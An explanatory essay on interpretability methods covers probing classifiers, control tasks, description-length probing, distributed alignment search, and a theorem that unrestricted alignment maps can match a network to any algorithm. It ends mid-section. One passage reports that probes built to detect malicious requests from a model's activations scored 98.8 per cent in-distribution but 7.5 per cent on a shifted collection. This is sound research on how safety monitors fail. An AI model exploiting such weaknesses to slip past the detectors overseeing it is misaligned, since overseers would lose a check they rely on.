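# Can Flexible Interpretability Methods Find Any Structure in Any Neural Network, and Can Generalisation Tests Tell?

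## What does it mean to find a variable or an algorithm inside a network?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone who has the weights can already account for every output in terms of vectors and matrices. But that account doesn't help a person understand the principles at work. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description, made up of variables that people can name (such as whether two objects are the same, or whether a sentence contains a negation) and an algorithm that combines them. Saying that a network represents such a variable, or implements such an algorithm, means that the description fits the network's internal computation as well as its outputs.

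Researchers usually support these claims with tools they have trained, and a trained tool with enough capacity can supply the structure it was meant to detect. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted version of one popular kind of tool can match a network to any algorithm that computes the same function. The significance of such a match depends on how the tools work.

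### Activations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. This new list is the layer's activation, or hidden state, for the given input, and each number in it belongs to one neuron. A layer of 16 neurons turns every input into a point in 16-dimensional space. BERT, an early transformer (the architecture behind current language models), has 768 numbers per layer for each token of text. In a plain feed-forward network, the later layers receive only the activation, written h.

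A probe is a separate model that predicts a chosen property from h. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text. Without changing that network, a researcher collects its activations, labels the words with their parts of speech, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about parts of speech. The score depends on the probe and the labelled dataset as much as on the network, which is one reason researchers have argued for years about how powerful a probe should be.

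Even a flawless probe cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing and reviews several experiments on it. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations, and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily cause a large drop in performance. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a property never varied, so that it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property from those networks.

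More recent work finds the same gap in other settings. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) concerns small models of nested brackets, where the correct mechanism is known. Probes recovered three variables: the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the tree, and the bracket on top of the stack (the most recent one still open). Deleting the directions the probes found for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the model's attention to the top-of-stack bracket destroyed performance. These results are not strictly comparable, because deleting a direction and blocking attention are different operations, but the near-zero effect for depth and distance is evidence against the model relying on those directions.

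Conversely, a poor probe score does not rule out a causal role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer tokens changes the predicted count, even though probes recover little about the count from those tokens.

### From interventions to algorithms

Researchers intervene on a network by changing part of an activation midway through a run, letting the remaining layers finish, and looking at the output. The crudest intervention is ablation, which overwrites the part with zeros or an average. Ablation can show that a part matters, but it gives little idea of what the part contributes, because the output of a broken computation looks much the same whichever part was broken.

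An interchange intervention is more informative. The researcher runs the network on a base input and replaces part of the activation with the value that part takes on a second input, the source. The researcher then judges the result against the output that a proposed algorithm predicts.

In this literature, an algorithm is a causal graph. It has input variables, intermediate variables and an output, connected by arrows that never form a loop, and a rule that computes each variable from those pointing to it. Sutter and colleagues also require the graph to give the right answer to the task on every ordinary input. The graph is causal in the sense that one can override a variable's rule by setting the variable to any chosen value, leave the other rules unchanged, and compute the resulting output.

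The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, took from developmental and cognitive psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is

$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big),$$

so y is true when both pairs match or when neither does. One algorithm for the task computes the left equality and the right equality and then compares them. Another computes only the left equality, and does the rest in a single final step. A third just copies x₁ into an intermediate variable and leaves all the work to the end. All three give the same answer on every input, so nobody can tell them apart by watching answers. They come apart when someone overrules an intermediate variable.

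For example, in the first algorithm, the base input (A, A, B, B) makes both equalities true, so y is true. The source input (C, D, E, F) makes both equalities false, so y is again true. Suppose we run the algorithm on the base input but set the left equality to its value on the source, which is false. The right equality is still true, so the two values differ and the algorithm predicts that y becomes false.

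To test this on a network, a researcher must first propose which part of which layer's activation carries the left equality. She runs the network on the source and records that part. Then she runs it on the base up to the same layer, overwrites only that part with the recorded values, and runs the remaining layers. The intervention succeeds if the network outputs false.

This choice of source makes the test fairly specific. Without the intervention, the network answers true on both the base and the source. The answer would stay true if the overwritten part carried nothing relevant, or if it carried both equalities, since the network would then in effect be processing the source. If the part carries only the left equality, the network should output false. It could also output false by accident, since there are only two possible answers.

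Researchers therefore run many interventions and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same intervention. According to Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm's variables and on the matching parts of the network have matching effects.

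This holds by construction in a small network whose weights Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand for their 2025 paper. In its first hidden layer, four neurons carry the left equality and the other four carry the right. With three shapes in four positions there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 pairs of base and source, or 531,441 triples when each equality comes from a separate source. The paper comes with code that checks whether the network matches the algorithm.

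### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

Trained networks are rarely so tidy. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a network that computes "p and q" using two hidden neurons. The inputs are 0 or 1, the weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, and the network outputs true if the two hidden values sum to more than 1.8. It gives the correct output for all four possible inputs.

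Suppose the first neuron stands for p. The base (0, 1) produces the activation (−0.34, 0.94), whose sum is 0.60, so the output is false. The source (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28). Taking p from the source should turn "false and true" into "true and true" and make the output true. But overwriting the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the output stays false.

If we first rotate the activation back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are p and q. We then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, which gives (0.60, 1.28). These sum to 1.88, so the output is true, as predicted. The algorithm fits this network exactly, but a researcher who had tried only individual neurons would have rejected it.

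The rotation here is an alignment map, an invertible function φ that re-expresses an activation as a new list of coordinates z = φ(h), so that separate blocks of z can stand for separate variables. Usually some coordinates are left over and belong to no variable. To swap the left equality, one computes z for both inputs, takes the left-equality block from the source and everything else from the base, and maps the result back:

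$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(z^{\text{source}}_{\text{left}},\; z^{\text{base}}_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The map has to be invertible because the later layers can only process an activation in its original form.

With hundreds of neurons nobody can guess φ. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same 2023 paper introduced, trains it. The researcher fixes an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, and generates many examples. Each example consists of a base, one or more sources and the output y that the algorithm predicts after the swap. The network's weights stay frozen. Gradient descent changes φ alone, in whatever direction makes the intervened network more likely to give the predicted outputs. For one source per example, the loss is

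$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{n} \log p_{\phi}\big(y^{(n)} \mid x^{(n)}_{\text{base}},\, x^{(n)}_{\text{source}}\big),$$

where p_φ is the probability that the network assigns to the predicted output after an interchange intervention through φ. A term is zero when the network gives that output with certainty, and grows as the probability falls.

The loss depends only on outputs, so it does not measure whether the swapped coordinates track the left equality in any other sense. Sutter and colleagues observe that users of DAS assume a map with low loss is sufficient evidence for the abstraction.

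On the hierarchical equality task, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a trained network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight coordinates for each equality. They found an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50, about chance, in the third. In the first layer, the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and the algorithm that copies x₁ scored 0.52 under DAS. The natural reading is that the network has both equalities available in the first layer, in directions that combine several neurons, and that a rotation can no longer separate them by the last layer.

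A second experiment in the same paper gives some reason for caution even when the score is perfect. It used a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ in a single word. DAS found a variable for whether one word entails the other (as "dog" entails "mammal"), with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation, trained inside that variable's coordinates, split them almost perfectly into the identities of the first and second words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the supposed entailment variable was a pair of stored words. The same check failed to split the left equality variable, with an IIA of 0.51 or below, which supports the claim that the equality network had computed a relation.

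### Three hypotheses about encoding

What kind of function should φ be? The answer depends on how one thinks networks encode information, and Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses.

According to the privileged bases hypothesis, each variable has its own set of individual neurons. The matching alignment map is the identity, which leaves the activation unchanged. According to the linear representation hypothesis, variables lie in linear subspaces, which are directions or sets of directions. Single neurons are a special case. The matching map is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space, as in the "p and q" example. Geiger and colleagues made this assumption when they first ran DAS.

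The non-linear representation hypothesis allows any form of encoding. For example, a property might be true when a two-dimensional activation lies far from the origin and false when it lies near. No rotation puts that property into one coordinate, but a change to polar coordinates does. Sutter and colleagues use a reversible neural network for non-linear maps like this, and they can raise its capacity by adding layers or width.

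There are decent reasons to want the third option. Networks compute non-linear functions, so it is not obvious why everything inside them should be linear, and Csordás and colleagues have reported "onion" representations, which are not linearly accessible, in simple recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues (2025) worry that the linear hypothesis is too restrictive to build into a theory, and they define causal abstraction to permit non-linear maps. But a map that can express any encoding can produce the right outputs in far more ways, including ways that have little to do with how the network normally works.

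### Kinds of test and spurious findings

The strength of a probe score or an IIA as evidence also depends on which examples it was measured on. The weakest evidence is a score on the same examples used to train the probe or the map. The IIA figures from 2023 were measured this way, and each is the best of three runs. This is probably not a serious problem for the small equality network, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers and can memorise little, but a rotation of BERT's 768 dimensions has up to 294,528.

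A held-out test uses examples that were not used for fitting but come from the same distribution. Sutter and colleagues compute IIA this way. Such a test can detect a map that has memorised particular examples, but not one that relies on a regularity found throughout the distribution, because the test examples share that regularity.

A shifted test uses examples that differ systematically from those used in fitting, such as sentences with names absent from the fitting data, or prompts from a different collection. The gap between held-out and shifted test scores can be large. *False Sense of Security* (2025) studies probes that read a language model's activations to detect malicious requests. One probe, trained on activations from Gemma-3-4b-it for a collection called ForbiddenQuestions, scored 98.8 per cent on data like its training data. It scored 7.5 per cent on HarmBench, a collection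 of harmful requests not used in its training.

A spurious finding is a structure that someone reports as part of a network's computation when it comes from the method, or only from the data. The measurement behind it may be correct. The probe on ForbiddenQuestions did score 98.8 per cent, and the mistake would be to conclude that the model has a general representation of harmfulness which the probe reads. *False Sense of Security* suggests that such probes may pick up surface patterns, and tests this by comparing them with simple classifiers trained on short word sequences, without access to the model's activations.

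Structure that comes from the method is harder to see, because the method's own training produces it. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) reports the concern that a larger probe may "learn the task". For example, a multi-layer probe trained to tag parts of speech might extract little more than the word's identity from an activation and learn the tagging rule from the labelled examples.

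## How much can a flexible probe read out of any network?

People who worry that a large probe may "learn the task" assume that learning a task differs from reading the answer out of the activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this difference disappears if probing is defined as measuring information. Under that definition, a perfect probe does equally well on any network that keeps its inputs distinct, whether or not the network has been trained. Most experiments in this debate date from 2018 to 2020 and concern language encoders that are tiny by today's standards, but the mathematics doesn't depend on network size.

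### The data-processing argument

Let S be a randomly drawn sentence, T a property of it, and R = f(S) the activation that the network computes from it. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits it takes to specify T with no other information. H(T | R) is the number of bits it still takes for someone who knows R. The mutual information between T and R is the difference:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

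A probe q assigns a probability to each value of T on the basis of R. Its average loss,

$$H_q(T \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(T \mid R)\big],$$

cannot fall below H(T | R), so H(T) − H_q(T | R) is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended the best-performing probe one can train, however complex, at a time when the usual advice was to keep probes simple.

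The trouble comes from a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, by which computing a function of S cannot add information about T:

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

If f is injective, so that different sentences give different activations, one can in principle recover S from R. Applying the inequality to this reverse step gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R), so the two quantities are equal. An ideal probe on the activations then does as well as an ideal probe on the raw sentence. Its score depends on the language and the labels, and would be the same for any injective network.

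For example, suppose two symbols x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let T be whether they are equal, which takes one bit to specify. Suppose the network is a single neuron with arbitrary weights, h = 0.3x₁ + 0.5x₂. The equal pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give activations of 0 and 0.8, and the unequal pairs give 0.3 and 0.5. All four values differ, so I(T;R) is the full bit. A probe with two hidden units can classify every pair correctly by computing |h − 0.4|, which is 0.4 for equal pairs and 0.1 for unequal ones. The probe does all the comparing, since the neuron only computes a weighted sum.

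A neuron that copied x₁ and dropped x₂ would carry zero bits about whether the two are equal, so mutual information can at least detect that a network has lost something. An injective map loses nothing, but injectivity isn't necessary, since the sum x₁ + x₂ gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same value and still keeps the whole bit about equality.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT is injective, meaning that it never gives the same vector to two different words in context. They reasoned that an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, and they set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

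Their experiments show how far real probes are from the ideal. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from multilingual BERT and from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, where a tag has an entropy of 3.61 bits, the probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. The probe did better with BERT in only five of the eleven languages. In Basque, for example, it left 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText.

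Under the injectivity assumption, BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, so it must contain at least as much information as the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the contrary result for Basque to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. So even a probe built to estimate mutual information partly measures how easy the information is to extract.

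### Random encoders and useless properties

Experimenters had already encountered this in practice. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, for encoders that turn a sentence into one vector. They tested one encoder, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps each unit's largest value, both with random weights and after training on several tasks, including English–French translation.

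A probe scored 89.2 per cent with the random encoder and 89.5 per cent with the translation encoder when identifying the tense of the main verb, where guessing gives 50 per cent. When identifying whether the subject was singular or plural, it scored 85.8 and 90.3 per cent. The probe therefore achieved nearly all of the tense score, and most of the score for number, without translation training. A researcher who had seen only the translation encoder's scores might have credited that training with teaching the network grammar.

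These encoders were only partly random, because their inputs were pre-trained fastText word vectors. Averaging those vectors gave 89.1 per cent on tense, so the random encoder's success on that task is unsurprising. But on detecting sentences in which one noun or verb had been swapped for another, averaging gave only 54.2 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for the random encoder and 73.2 per cent for the translation encoder. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture must contribute something, though they could not say exactly what.

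In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show a similar pattern for properties that a task doesn't require. They trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense. A probe on one recurrent encoder still recovered tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The probe could not have memorised the verbs that carried the tense in its test set, because none of them carried it in its training set.

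Much of this information came from pre-trained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above the 50 per cent baseline. They then built an artificial task in which the network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. The inserted letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded it less. Giving the probe more units did not consistently raise its score.

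A smaller probe would not help here, because the activations did contain information about tense. Limiting a probe's capacity addresses a different concern, that the probe does the computation itself, as it did in the single-neuron example.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Mutual information treats an encrypted message and its plain text as equally informative, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, used this case to motivate a definition that depends on who is reading. One first fixes a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the smallest average loss that any member of the family achieves:

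$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that X brings over predicting without it:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

If V contains every possible function, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information for anyone who cannot break the code.

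In the single-neuron example, let V be logistic regression, which passes a weighted version of h through a smooth threshold. The equal pairs lie symmetrically at both ends of the line, with the unequal pairs in the middle, so the best such predictor ignores h and gives each answer a probability of one half. The usable information is therefore zero bits. If a later layer computed the equality and stored it in its own neuron, the usable information would be one bit. This increase matches what people usually mean when they say a network has worked something out.

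But if V includes probes with two hidden units, the original neuron already provides one bit. So the definition makes the dependence on capacity explicit but doesn't determine which capacity is right. Xu and colleagues regard the explicit assumption as an advantage. They also prove that one can estimate V-information from samples, with an error bound that grows with the complexity of V and typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses the measure and describes it as relative to an observer.

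### Control tasks and selectivity

A more practical approach is to measure how well the probe does when there is nothing linguistic to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. If "walk" draws the label "adverb", then every "walk" in the corpus is an adverb. A probe can only do well on this control task by identifying each word and memorising its label. For words that never occur in the training set, it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang defined

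$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. Their default probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. They then tried several ways of restricting the probes. The last two rows of the table show the restricted versions they chose for this task.

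| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer with 1,000 units raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. Cutting that layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. It did not help, and at one common setting it lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Even the linear probe memorised far more than one might expect of a simple model.

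The case for simple probes was weaker on a harder task, finding each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 per cent with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent, but its selectivity was −0.7, so it learned the random rule slightly better than the grammar. Hewitt and Liang acknowledged that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about trees, and that a researcher might sometimes prefer the larger probe.

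Accuracy and selectivity ranked ELMo's first and second layers differently. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 per cent on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer may just make it easier for the probe to recognise the word and look up its usual tag. An untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3 per cent, nearly the same as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

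High control accuracy shows that the probe could have memorised a great deal, but not that it relied on memorisation in the real task. Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is an odd standard of comparison because it removes all ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task. A lookup table would do best on the control task, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

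*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which uses random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, contrary to the study's other tests. The study therefore questions whether random labels isolate the probe's own contribution, since the model being probed may make even random labels easier to learn.

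### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring effort and accuracy together. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels exactly. The message can be short if the activations have a simple relation to the labels.

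In the variational code, Alice pays for the probe itself as well as for the labels the probe fails to predict. They agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights θ, training produces a distribution β, and the length of the message is

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}\Big].$$

The first term measures how far β is from the prior and gives the description length of the probe. The second gives the description length of the labels.

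The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any compression, which takes log₂K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end of the data:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

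Here θᵢ are the weights trained on the first tᵢ labels, and t_m = n. The code is short when the probe does well after only a few examples.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word vectors, below the contextual layers, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7). But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. The gap was much wider on the first contextual layer, at 515 kilobits against 96. They also tried ten probe sizes on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of the sizes, but description length was shorter for the real task at all ten.

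The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. Voita and Titov report that, on the first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real task, and to 272 and 260 for the control task. This supports Hewitt and Liang's finding that ordinary probes are far larger than part-of-speech tagging requires.

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random matrices in place of its contextual layers. A part-of-speech probe on the first contextual layer scored 97.8 per cent with the trained network and 95.7 per cent with the random one, and the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Across seven tasks, two layers, and the online and variational codes, the trained network gave the shorter code in 27 of 28 comparisons. The exception was the variational code for coreference (whether two phrases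 refer to the same thing), which was slightly shorter with the random second layer.

### Pareto probing

Description length combines a probe's accuracy and complexity into one number, which requires a choice about how to weigh them. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues pointed out in *Pareto Probing* (2020) that the variational code depends on the prior, and that a suitable prior can make almost any probe look simple. The online code has no explicit prior, but the sender and receiver must still agree on an architecture and a learning algorithm.

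*Pareto Probing* instead reports the whole trade-off. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting these optimal probes gives a frontier for each representation, and the area under it (the Pareto hypervolume) serves as a summary score. For linear probes with weight matrix W, Pimentel and colleagues traced the frontier by minimising

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$$

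for many values of λ. The nuclear norm ‖W‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, a measure of its size, and a larger λ forces a simpler probe. For non-linear probes they measured complexity by shuffling the labels and recording how many of them the probe could memorise.

The results are evidence against choosing the simplest probe. With very simple probes, the best representation for part-of-speech labelling was usually a one-hot encoding, which only identifies the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues called it "nonsensical" to conclude that such encodings contain more linguistic structure than BERT. They blamed the task, in which looking up each word's tag in a dictionary made from the training set already gives 86 per cent accuracy in English.

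They then tested full dependency parsing, which requires the structure of the whole sentence. In English the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT led in four of the five languages and scored slightly below fastText in Marathi. The harder task distinguished the representations, which the easy one had not, and this was probably a more useful lesson than the summary score.

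### The choice of capacity

By the end of 2020, the two camps agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. Pimentel and colleagues accepted the need for control baselines, and Hewitt and Liang had noted in 2019 that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data could learn any task from a lossless representation. High accuracy from a flexible probe was therefore weak evidence about a network. It was more interesting to measure how easily a probe could extract the property, and researchers had several reasonable ways to do so.

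Probing research lacked an agreed, principled way to choose probe capacity. Researchers can compare probes by selectivity, but that does not determine how much accuracy to give up for higher selectivity. V-information requires choosing a family of predictors, and description length requires choosing a prior or a learning procedure. A Pareto frontier avoids choosing a single trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but its shape depends on the measure of complexity, and Pimentel and colleagues called the evaluation of complexity "a very open problem".

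One proposal is to match the probe to the part of the network that reads the activation next. This is a reasonable argument for using linear probes on a classifier's last hidden layer, which feeds into a linear classifier. It is less convincing for a middle layer, because the remaining layers can compute non-linear functions. A probe as powerful as all those layers might again compute the property itself, and it still would not show whether the network uses the property.

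Researchers continue to use these tools. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) creates a part-of-speech control task using Hewitt and Liang's method, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's capacity. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describe implementations of description-length probes.

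Controls have also become more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. To test for this, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat the control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. This is good evidence that the probes don't rely on position alone, but the researchers had to suspect that shortcut before they could test for it.

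## Why can an unrestricted alignment map match a network to any algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a researcher who may use any alignment map can always find one that makes a network pass interchange interventions for a chosen algorithm. Such a result had seemed much harder to fake than a probe's, because a flexible probe can compute a property itself, while in an interchange intervention the network's own later layers have to produce the output that the algorithm predicts.

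### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 concerns an algorithm A and a network N that meet five conditions. It guarantees that some alignment map, made up of one invertible function per layer, gives every interchange intervention the effect that A predicts. For a single variable v, this means that

$$\arg\max_{y}\; p_N\big(y \mid x_{\text{base}},\; z_v \leftarrow z_v(x_{\text{source}})\big) \;=\; f_A\big(x_{\text{base}},\; v \leftarrow v(x_{\text{source}})\big)$$

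for every base and every source. The left side is the network's most probable output after the swap, and the right side is the output that the algorithm predicts. The theorem also covers interventions on several variables at once, and sources whose own run included an intervention. So A reaches an IIA of 100 per cent, and so does any rival algorithm for the same task, each with its own map.

The conditions are as follows.

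- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
- Every layer is injective, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output there is some activation from which the later layers make that output the clear winner, whether or not any input produces that activation.
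- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, a variable that depends on another sits in a later layer, and each layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
- The network solves the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network solves the task, and the proof never needs to know.

### An example with four inputs

Suppose the task is to compute a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits a and b differ and 0 when they are equal. Algorithm 1 stores v = a and then computes v XOR b. Algorithm 2 stores v = b and then computes a XOR v.

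Suppose a network has a hidden layer of two neurons, with h₁ = a XOR b and h₂ = a. The later layers ignore h₂ and output 1 if h₁ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The network has already finished the task by this hidden layer, so neither algorithm naturally describes what the later layers do.

To build an alignment map anyway, start by giving each of the four activations a code.

| Input (a, b) | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Code | Output |
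|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 4) | 0 |

The first coordinate of the code will stand for v, and the second is spare. Each coordinate identifies the input on its own, so a lookup table can recover v from the first coordinate under both algorithms. Under Algorithm 1, for instance, codes 1 and 2 mean v is 0, and codes 3 and 4 mean v is 1.

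An interchange intervention takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base. With four inputs, there are 16 base–source pairs. In four of them, the base and the source are the same input, so the intervention changes nothing and the network gives its usual correct answer. The other 12 pairs produce mixtures such as (2, 1), which are not the code of any input. The inverse map must send each mixture to some activation, and so far nothing restricts which one.

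So we choose activations that give the predicted outputs. Any activation of the form (10, k) makes the network output 1, and any of the form (−10, k) makes it output 0. No input produces these activations. If we number the mixtures from 1 to 12 and use the number as k, each mixture gets its own activation and the map stays invertible.

The table gives the predictions of Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2, in that order, for every pair.

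| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

With base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), the mixture is (2, 1). Algorithm 1 takes a = 0 from the source and keeps b = 0, so it predicts 0. Algorithm 2 takes b = 1 from the source and keeps a = 0, so it predicts 1. Algorithm 1's map therefore sends (2, 1) to (−10, 1), and Algorithm 2's map sends it to (10, 1). The algorithms' predictions differ on 8 of the 16 pairs, all of them mixtures, but each algorithm has a map that scores 16 out of 16.

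The inverse map supplies the right answers from a table it contains, and the later layers only check the sign of a large number. Similarly, the probe did the comparing in the single-neuron example of the previous section.

A researcher who allowed only rotations would reject both algorithms for this layer. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), both algorithms predict 1, but swapping one rotated coordinate raises h₁ from 0 to at most 0.5, which isn't above the threshold.

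### The general construction

The proof works the same way for networks with infinitely many inputs. Countably many inputs, combined in countably many interventions, produce only countably many activations, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many real values. One can therefore choose codes so that no two share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate's value then determines the whole activation. Because the layer is injective, the activation determines the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.

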